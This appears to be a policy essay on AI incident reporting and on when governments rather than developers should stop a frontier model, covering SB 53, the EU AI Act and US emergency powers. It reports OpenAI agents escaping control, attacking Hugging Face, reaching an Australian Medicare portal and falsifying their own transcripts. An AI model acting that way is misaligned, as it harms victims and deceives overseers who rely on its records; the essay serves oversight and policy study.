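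California sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. If so, OpenAI had made at most about a third of them public. No court has tested these figures, and the larger one does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks. Many of the incidents may have been minor, but OpenAI was the first to decide which ones were.

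LawAI would replace most of these judgments with a list of observable events. A developer would have to report an autonomous cyberattack, an escape from its controls or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone was harmed. GovAI similarly wants the laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Officials would receive many more reports and would need staff to sort them. The extra work seems justified, since officials currently depend on each company to do the sorting in private. However, a list would not help when the company does not notice the event.

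### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It admitted the delay at a hearing in October.

OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on which day in August it found out. The next table shows when each deadline would have fallen if the law had covered the case. The first date in each range applies if OpenAI found out on 1 August, and the second if it found out on 31 August.

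| Deadline | Last day for notice | Compared with 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 16 August to 15 September | Between 25 days earlier and 5 days later |
| SB 53, 24 hours | 2 August to 1 September | 9 to 39 days earlier |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 4 August to 3 September | 7 to 37 days earlier |
| EU AI Act, "without undue delay" | No fixed date | Open to dispute |

California's ordinary 15-day deadline might not have made OpenAI's notice any earlier. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on or after 26 August, its notice on 10 September would have met that deadline. The 24-hour deadline is shorter, but it applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which access to a website does not normally create. New York's deadline would have brought the notice forward by at least a week. The 48-hour deadline that California's advisers now propose, according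 to CalMatters, would have brought it forward by one more day.

The laws would have helped less than these comparisons suggest. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the first three of California's categories don't cover access to a government portal that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion. The ordinary reports would also have gone to officials in California, New York or Brussels, rather than to the Australian government, which needed the warning. SB 53 allows Cal OES to forward a report to the US federal government, which could have passed it on, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. As for the European duty, LawAI writes that OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office.

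Most of the delay came before any of these reporting periods would have begun. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. One passage of the California committee's analysis described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which in this case would have meant 3 July. OpenAI could not have met that date, because it did not yet know there was anything to report. LawAI has proposed requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would address the delay in detection and make it riskier for a company to avoid looking for incidents.

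None of the deadlines, as written, would clearly have changed the outcome. A 72-hour rule that covered the event and sent the report to the affected government would have given Australian officials one to five more weeks to look for damage and secure the portal. But only better monitoring at OpenAI could have interrupted the access in June.

### Reports without evidence

A late report is even less useful if the records behind it are gone. The state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep, a problem LaRoche calls the forensic gap. SB 53's one record-keeping rule requires a company that redacts its published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years. According to LaRoche, no such rule protects the logs of an incident.

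In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access at least 44 days after it happened. A company that deleted its agents' logs after, say, 30 days would have lost the best evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

The logs that survive may also be unreliable. LawAI notes that some agents falsified their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack, so investigators also need records from the systems the agents attacked. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but smaller victims may not keep such good logs. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that an outsider may have corrupted a model's training data weeks or months earlier, and that the only sign may be a subtle statistical shift in the model's answers, which ordinary security logs do not record.

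What a company must tell the government affects who really decides whether to stop a model. Before suspending a model or allowing it to restart, an official needs to know whether the fault lies in the model itself, the barriers around it or the instructions it received. Without evidence of this, the official has to accept the developer's explanation, so in practice the developer makes the decision, whatever the law says.

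LawAI recommends that California require companies to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. It also recommends letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a company to investigate particular questions, and bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, a list of the data that developers must preserve, and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve records would begin only when an emergency order is issued.

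Existing powers fill part of the gap. LawAI acknowledges that California's Department of Justice and other agencies can already investigate under their general powers, and the state's figure of more than 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told investigators. But *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his investigation only in September, about two months after the attack. Even so, he complains that OpenAI failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. An automatic duty to preserve evidence would have applied from July, before anyone had decided to investigate.

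### Whether enforcement discourages disclosure

Stricter reporting duties could also leave the government knowing less. If telling the government about an incident can lead to a lawsuit, a company has a reason to investigate less, classify events as minor and put as little as possible in writing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent holds back information for much the same reason.

In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so one penalty costs it less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If the company thinks it has an even chance of being caught, the expected penalty for not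 reporting is at most $500,000, which may be far less than the cost of a lawsuit that an honest report could bring.

Bonta's suit against OpenAI gives some support to the worry. He filed it on 16 November, four months after the attack, and is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and a court order changing the company's practices. By then, OpenAI had published a technical report and opened its systems to outside reviewers. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Another developer might conclude that openness had made OpenAI an easier target.

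The case also supports the opposite conclusion. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and misleading the public, and complains that it disclosed too little. Silence would not have hidden the attack, which Hugging Face had already announced, though it might have hidden who was responsible. One lawsuit cannot show how other companies will behave, but it shows that they have to consider the risk.

California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the public will receive only an anonymised annual summary. This keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but does little to protect a company from enforcement. The law allows the Attorney General, whose office brings the lawsuits, to forward incident reports, which implies that the office can obtain them. The EU protects companies slightly more, because a report there does not count as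 an admission of wrongdoing.

A safe harbour would go further by protecting a company from penalties for what it reports. LawAI cites aviation as a model. It also suggests a milder version in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. GovAI recommends pilot schemes. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes legal protection. For a voluntary scheme, it proposes a deposit that developers would gradually get back as long as they took part in good faith. But a reckless company could use reporting to escape liability, so a safe harbour should probably exclude gross negligence and incidents that the company first tried to hide.

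Even a generous safe harbour can remove only the fine, not the risk that the government will suspend the model, which a developer may fear most. A government that wants notice so it can protect the public cannot promise to leave a dangerous model running. For a company that earns billions from a model, a suspension could cost far more than any penalty in SB 53. Governments could reduce this fear, but not remove it, by using narrow and temporary measures where these are enough.

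Governments can rely less on a company's willingness to report if its employees and the public can report too. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that this shifts the burden of reporting imminent harm from the company to an ambiguously defined group of its staff. Members of the public, including victims of an attack, can submit reports through the state portal that developers use. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

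## When a company's decision becomes a public one

A workable handoff point, where the right to decide passes from a company to a government, needs a condition, someone with the right to declare that the condition holds, and a specified degree of authority that then transfers. If the condition is "serious danger", the decision stays with the company when only the company may declare it, and belongs to the government from the start when officials may declare it without giving reasons.

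The US government had published no such condition when it acted against Fable 5 in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria, including the threshold that separates a bug the company can patch from a national-security emergency. Five tests could plausibly serve as the condition.

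### Harm to people outside the company

The simplest test is whether the model has harmed anyone outside the company.

1. A company may decide for itself about risks that fall only on people who accepted them.
2. Once a model harms outsiders, they bear the cost of the company's decisions without having a say in them.
3. Decisions that impose costs on people without a say should pass to a body that answers to those people.
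4. The government answers to them.
5. So the decision should pass to the government once harm reaches outsiders.

Premise 3 is the weakest because it would cover far too much. Cars injure pedestrians every day, and the usual remedy is compensation afterwards, not letting officials run the car company. But compensation works only when money can repair the harm and the company has enough of it. Mass deaths don't meet those conditions, so the test is reasonable for severe harm but too broad for lesser harm.

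Waiting for harm can also mean acting too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination and applies them to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a milder alert, and three needed no international response. The criteria allow escalation before any harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage it leads to. Public health has a similar rule, under which a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. But stopping a model is much more disruptive than alerting other countries, so a government should need stronger evidence to do it.

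California is considering a similar change to incident reporting. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend how companies could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Some harms build up without any single event that looks like an emergency. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a constant level of harm were enough to justify a government takeover, the government would permanently control decisions about ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm. That would give officials a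 usable test for when to step in, as long as companies do not set their own baselines.

### A model the company cannot contain alone

1. A decision to contain a model is useful only if whoever makes it can carry it out, or can make others do so.
2. In some incidents, the model runs on machines or networks that the company does not control.
3. The government can act on those machines and networks.
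4. So decisions about them should pass to the government.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful here. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that the US government's AI plan left gaps and open questions about who had the authority to act (CNAS (2025)). In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" but that containing a system worldwide would be almost impossible. The decision could therefore pass from the company to the government when neither can act on it.

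To justify taking over a decision, the government only has to be able to do more than the company. It can order a cloud provider to cut off a customer or ask another country's police for help, which a developer cannot do. The government is therefore justified in taking over decisions about those measures, while the company stays in charge of everything it can still control.

Some incidents may move too fast for a company to hand the decision to the government. Gruetzemacher distinguishes an AI system that deliberately resists control from an accident, such as a group of agents competing for resources faster than people can intervene. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Whoever sets the trigger decides in advance when the system stops, so whether that should be the company or the government has to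 be settled before an incident.

### A company that can act but refuses

1. A dangerous model is running, and the company could contain it.
2. The company refuses.
3. The refusal is a mistake.
4. Only a body with authority over the company can correct the mistake, and the government has that authority or could acquire it.
5. So the decision should pass to the government.

Premise 3 is the one to question, because a company may refuse after studying the problem and finding little danger. If officials can treat any refusal as a failure, the company has the right to decide only while it agrees with them. To avoid this, officials would have to prove the danger with other evidence, and the refusal would determine only who acts. California's advisers propose a standard of "compelling evidence", according to UA.News.

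Refusals can also be hard to recognise. A company that is "still investigating" has neither acted nor refused, and it has reasons to delay. Vermeer told Hall that incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where a company could build one easily. It would help if officials set a deadline when they described the danger and asked for a specific measure, then treated silence after a few hours as a refusal. The company could use that time to offer a narrower fix.

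### A company with a stake in the answer

1. During an incident, someone has to judge how serious it is from incomplete evidence.
2. The company pays much of the cost of stopping, while other people bear much of the harm if the model keeps running.
3. People in that position tend to underestimate the danger, even in good faith.
4. The government would judge more reliably.
5. So the government should judge how serious the incident is.

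A small calculation shows why premise 2 matters. Suppose that stopping a model costs C and prevents a harm H, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Stopping is worthwhile when pH is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / H

Suppose also that a stop would cost society $100 million in total and that the harm, if it happened, would be $1 billion (all figures here are invented). The public is better off with a stop once the probability of harm is above 10 percent. The company would bear $80 million of the cost of stopping but expects to pay for only $200 million of the harm, so its threshold is 80/200, or 40 percent. If the probability is between 10 and 40 percent, a company that considers only its own interests keeps the model running even though stopping it would be better for the public.

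Legal liability narrows this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants liability combined with third-party audits, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

Premise 4 is the weakest because officials have interests too. They may fear blame for a disaster more than blame for an unnecessary shutdown, or they may already be in a dispute with the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the resulting litigation was still under way that summer, according to the Atlantic Council. Premise 2 also describes almost every company at almost any time, so if a commercial interest were enough to move the decision to the government, companies would almost never get to make it.

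It is best to have one agency judge how severe an incident is and another order the model stopped. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests frontier models, write a finding on severity. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could restrict a model only on the basis of that finding.

Private assessors could do similar work, but they would need protection from the companies they assess. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The security researcher Gary McGraw compared placing evaluators inside AI companies to expecting cult members to report objectively on their cult, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). California's advisers suggest that the state could choose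 the auditor for each evaluation, which would remove part of the pressure.

### A withdrawal that would harm people

1. Once people depend on a model, stopping it can hurt them, and so can leaving it on.
2. Either choice therefore puts some members of the public at risk to protect others.
3. Only a body that answers to all of them should make that choice.
4. The government is such a body.
5. So the decision to withdraw the model should pass to the government.

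This argument also applies to a company that is eager to act, because a company's interests can lead it to stop a model too early as well as too late. Suppose that in the calculation above, patients rely on the model, and the total cost of stopping it rises to $900 million. The public's threshold rises to 90 percent, while the company's stays at 40 percent. Between 40 and 90 percent, the company would withdraw the model even though the public would be better off keeping it.

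One objection to premise 3 is that manufacturers often recall faulty products on their own initiative. Every successful product creates some dependence, so a company could lose control of its model just because it sold well, and the faulty model would keep running while officials deliberated. This is a good reason to limit the handoff. The company should remain free to issue warnings and switch off the faulty function immediately. Officials should decide only the timing of a full withdrawal and what help users receive.

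Premise 4 also fails for users in other countries. After the Fable 5 order, *Who pulls the plug*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, described dependence on a foreign technology company as a "single point of failure" outside the control of UK organisations and their government. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, by the American law firm Steptoe, recommended that firms not rely on a single model for anything critical. Having a backup reduces the disruption from a stop. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are also more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. Preparation is harder for power grids and financial systems. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) lists their close connections as one of the obstacles to an abrupt shutdown.

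### Four invented cases

Applying the tests to the same incidents shows how far they agree. The four cases below are invented.

In a hypothetical case, an unreleased model deletes files on its developer's own test servers. Staff cut it off within an hour, correct its permissions and confirm that it reached nothing outside the company. The company has some interest in calling the fault minor, but nothing is left to contain, so the government has no decision to take over. Notifying the government, the lowest level of involvement, is enough, and is worth doing if the same fault could affect other developers. Gomez and colleagues would issue an alert for a near miss in that situation.

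Suppose thieves steal the weights of a commercial model and the files appear on servers in another country, but nobody has used them in an attack yet. The developer could switch off its own service, but its customers would lose access and the stolen copy would keep running. Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm. Decisions about the stolen copy belong on the fifth rung, where officials both decide and act. They would warn likely targets, block connections and ask the other country to seize the servers. The developer can keep control of its own service.

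Even a government's order to stop a model offers limited protection, because it may have no force abroad. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) quotes a related objection that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm the UK even if it had a kill switch.

A researcher might get around a popular model's safeguards and have it look for weaknesses in software. Officials might consider this dangerous, while the company calls the risk minor because rival models can do the same, and refuses to suspend the model. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5. The security expert Bruce Schneier partly supported it by estimating that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year, according to Berkman Klein Center's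 *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026).

If he is right, withdrawing one model gains only a few months, though those months could still be valuable to people repairing the software. Every company can also point to its rivals' models, so if that were a complete defence, no company would have to act. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", which is better read as a reason to examine all the models than to ignore one of them.

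The company's refusal and its commercial interest are both reasons to hand the decision to the government in this case, but neither shows that the model is dangerous. The government should start at the second rung, consultation, and get an independent assessment within days. If the assessor finds a serious danger and the company still refuses, officials should move to the fourth rung and order the narrowest measure that works. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before any order to suspend public access. That would protect companies from orders based on weak evidence, but it would also block an order when the assessor expects a severe attack that hasn't happened yet.

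In the final case, 200 hospitals use a model to sort emergency patients by urgency, and after an update it starts to underrate the urgency of some heart attacks. Its developer can no longer run the earlier version and wants to withdraw the model that night. Many of the hospitals need two days to bring in enough staff to sort patients by hand. The developer is able and willing to act, but fear of lawsuits may make it act faster than is good for the patients.

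This case calls for the third rung, where a health regulator must consent to a full withdrawal. The developer should warn the hospitals immediately and stop the model from assessing patients with chest pain. If the regulator does not answer within a few hours, the developer should be free to withdraw the model without consent. Otherwise, a faulty model could keep running just because the regulator's office was closed.

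| Test | Internal fault, already fixed | Stolen model files | Disputed way around safeguards | Faulty hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it harmed outsiders? | No | Not yet, but the risk is serious | Not yet, and the risk is in dispute | Yes |
| Is the company unable to contain it alone? | No | Yes | No | Partly: it cannot supply hospital staff |
| Can the company act but refuses? | No | No | Yes, though it may be right | No |
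| Do its interests make its judgment unreliable? | Slightly | Slightly | Yes, towards continuing | Yes, towards stopping too soon |
| Would withdrawal harm people who depend on it? | No | Not for the stolen copy | Some, mostly financially | Yes |
| Rung warranted | 1: notice | 5: takeover, for the stolen copy only | 2: consultation, then 4: an order if an assessor confirms the danger | 3: consent to a full withdrawal |

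The tests give largely the same answer for the internal fault but different answers for the other cases. A law that applied only after outsiders were harmed would cover the hospitals but miss the stolen files. California's advisers would let the state step in when a company cannot or will not act, which covers the stolen files and possibly the disputed safeguards. It does not clearly cover the hospitals, where the danger is that a willing company acts too quickly. A single test or a single rung is therefore a poor basis for a law.

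Invented cases cannot show how often the tests give different results in practice, and real incidents can be harder to classify. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took nine days to connect the harm to its own agents. During that time, the harm test supported handing the decision to the government, but officials would not have known which company to give an order to. Once OpenAI knew, it began containing the agents itself, so there was little reason to transfer the decision on the grounds that it could not or would not act.

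### Three views of who should decide

People who favour leaving the decision to companies argue that companies know their systems best. They take some of their evidence from RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which says that private firms do most frontier research, that technology advances faster than regulation, and that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. RAND concludes that businesses and civil society should help, but not that companies should decide alone. The White House Accord comes closer to letting companies decide alone, since it leaves enforcement to the companies that signed it.

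A company can know its system well and still be slow to decide what to do in an incident. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School said that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 10 percent for its escalation procedures, because the framework mentioned involving senior decision-makers but included no procedure for incidents.

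People who want governments to make the decision argue that the public bears the risk. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that every sport has to "separate the referee from the team players", and that government should have the authority despite its current capabilities. The legal scholar David Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that if Congress does not act, US states have a moral duty to protect their citizens.

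*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. The poll result doesn't show whom they would trust to shut down an AI model.

A third group wants companies to act first and governments to step in when companies fail. California's advisers take this view of emergencies, although they want the state to set safety standards that companies must meet beforehand, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Toner told Axios that a good middle ground would "not put full control in either industry or government". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when third-party assessments show unacceptable risks.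 When Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both sides of that dispute could therefore accept a government override and still disagree about when to use it.

The three groups disagree partly about who has the better information. Developers can see what their models did, but they may not see the damage. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors identified a group of Russian influence campaigns that used AI, and Gomez and colleagues write that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the pattern. Governments could also learn more about the models themselves. Toner proposes assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, rather than rushing tests before a release.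 Regular assessments would weaken the case for company control, but they would not settle who should decide.

They also disagree about whether it is worse to stop a safe model or to leave a dangerous one running. In the earlier calculation, raising the possible harm from $1 billion to $100 billion lowers the public's threshold for a stop from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. People who take a catastrophe of that size seriously will want a stop on slight evidence, while those who doubt it will see a series of expensive false alarms. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A short suspension is usually the safer mistake because the company can reverse it, but at the hospitals, patients could die during a single night without the model.

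The remaining disagreement is about accountability. A company answers to its shareholders, its customers and the courts, and it may have to pay for the harm it causes. Officials answer to voters and the courts, but only if people can find out what they decided and why. A secret order therefore weakens the main argument for government control. Neither kind reliably extends across borders. When OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal, the affected public was Australian and couldn't vote out OpenAI's directors or the US government.

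## Powers governments already have to order a stop

The European Union's AI Act expressly allows officials to have a general-purpose AI model taken off the market. The United States has no comparable law, so US officials must use powers written for other purposes or persuade a judge to act. CalMatters reported that California's proposed shutdown power is still only a recommendation.

### The European Union

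In Europe, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to order a stop. Its AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and enforcement has three main steps.

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can require a developer to supply documents and other information showing that it complies with the Act. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.
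2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to matter across the EU. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

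The Commission may not have to follow these steps in order. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, only a request to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could argue that it may request one without evaluating the model, although a court might require at least as much evidence for the harsher measure. Officials may also talk to the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

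Measures under Article 93 are called requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined, as can a company that refuses access for an evaluation (Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*). *Article 101* allows fines only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and caps them at 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year and now earns €60 billion a year (both figures are invented), the maximum fine would be €600 million. That is less than four days of its current revenue, so a developer determined to keep its model running could afford it.

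Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. For measures such as a withdrawal, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to the procedural rights in EU product law, which normally give a company at least ten working days to be heard. Officials can skip this step when a decision is urgent.

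### Whether the European route is fast enough

The full process would probably take weeks or months, because the Commission has to wait for answers, arrange access to the model and sometimes appoint experts. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, lets the European Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the company broke the Act. The regulation sets no minimum waiting period, so an order could in principle follow within days or even hours.

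This power depends on a breach of the law as well as on danger. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious incident will often suggest a breach, but a developer could follow the rules and still produce a dangerous model. A company might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that deal with evaluations and fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures. A court would have to decide whether the Commission had given itself a power that lawmakers had not granted.

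Officials also need to know enough about a model to use the power to order a stop. In May 2026, they still depended on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but officials had not gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The European Commission can now demand access, including to a model's weights and to anything the developer's employees can use. It can also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what officials were testing. But in September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

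So far, the Commission is only known to have requested information. In late August it sent requests about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring to leading developers, and separate requests about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. On 6 November, 96 days after the enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents they had had, which models were responsible and which of the incidents had occurred in Europe.

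Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said investigations were a possible next step. The slow pace is weak evidence of how the Commission would handle an emergency, because OpenAI had contained the Hugging Face agents before the enforcement powers took effect. But it does suggest that officials would struggle to make a prima facie finding quickly without the developer's help.

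The Act may not cover purely internal models, in which case neither these powers nor the reporting duty would apply to them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the official is right, withdrawing a model from the market would achieve nothing if its developer had never sold it. Officials would have to ask the company to reduce the risk in another way, such as by ending the test. Models on the market before August 2025 face full enforcement only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

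Privacy law gives European regulators a quick way to stop an AI service. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after making changes. But regulators can use this power only if they can point to a misuse of personal data, and a model that attacks computer networks may not have misused any.

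### Federal powers in the United States

The Fable 5 order relied on export controls. Three other federal powers could stop a model in some circumstances, and companies can challenge the use of any of them in federal court. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government compel production, so it matters more for keeping a model running than for stopping one.

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Speed | Whom it reaches | Penalty for disobeying |
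|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | A national emergency caused by an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | Immediate | People and companies in transactions with a foreign interest | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations |
| Commerce Department rules on foreign technology | The Secretary of Commerce | A link to a foreign adversary and an unacceptable risk | Usually months | Suppliers tied to countries such as China and Russia, and their US customers | The same |
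| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | The FTC, with a judge's approval for urgent orders | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Days or weeks for a temporary order, often years for a final one | Most companies that do business in the US | Contempt of court, or civil penalties for breaking a final FTC order |

The president's emergency powers are the fastest, but they are hard to apply to a US developer. They require a foreign threat, and a model that escapes from an American data centre because of an American company's mistake is hardly that. The case for using them would be stronger if foreign hackers had stolen the model or were using it. The law also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials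 too.

The Commerce Department's rules would be more useful against a Chinese or Russian model. In June 2024 the department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It let Kaspersky keep updating existing customers' software for about 100 days to give them time to find a replacement. That delay is sensible when withdrawing a product people depend on, but it would be far too long for a model in the middle of an attack.

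The FTC can act against a purely American company. To call a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A 2021 FTC settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms built with users' photos, and one in 2023 barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Both followed investigations of past conduct, so they show what an FTC order can require but are little guide to how quickly the agency could stop a model.

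The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can evaluate AI models but cannot restrict them, even though it has more technical expertise in AI than most agencies that can. If its testers found a serious danger, they could warn the developer and tell other officials, who would then have to find a legal power that applied.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government review of models before their release. Developers choose whether to take part, and they can release a model even if officials object. There is no penalty for refusing and no binding decision to appeal. An opinion article in The Blaze portrayed the order as giving the president power to review models, but the article is unreliable on this point because it describes the order both as signed and as put on hold. An executive order alone cannot give an agency powers over private companies that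 Congress has not granted.

A voluntary framework can still put pressure on a company. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and received a binding order just ten days after Trump signed the executive order. Other developers now have reason to take such requests seriously. But the framework covers only the period before release, so it offers no procedure for a model that becomes dangerous later.

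### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The announcement did not specify the group's authority, and nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the White House Accord, according to El Cronista.

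The group's main task is to write a report within 120 days. If that period began with the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February 2027. The group will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other failures, and how the government could respond better, including under powers it already has (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches.

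The group can therefore advise on a stop but has no known power to order one. Some members have more authority in their own jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the FTC, which can sue a company. The group could speed up a response by deciding which agency should act, but that agency would still have to meet its own legal requirements. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the initiative for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

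### Asking a court to stop a model

State officials and private groups can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it, and can in some cases jail its executives.

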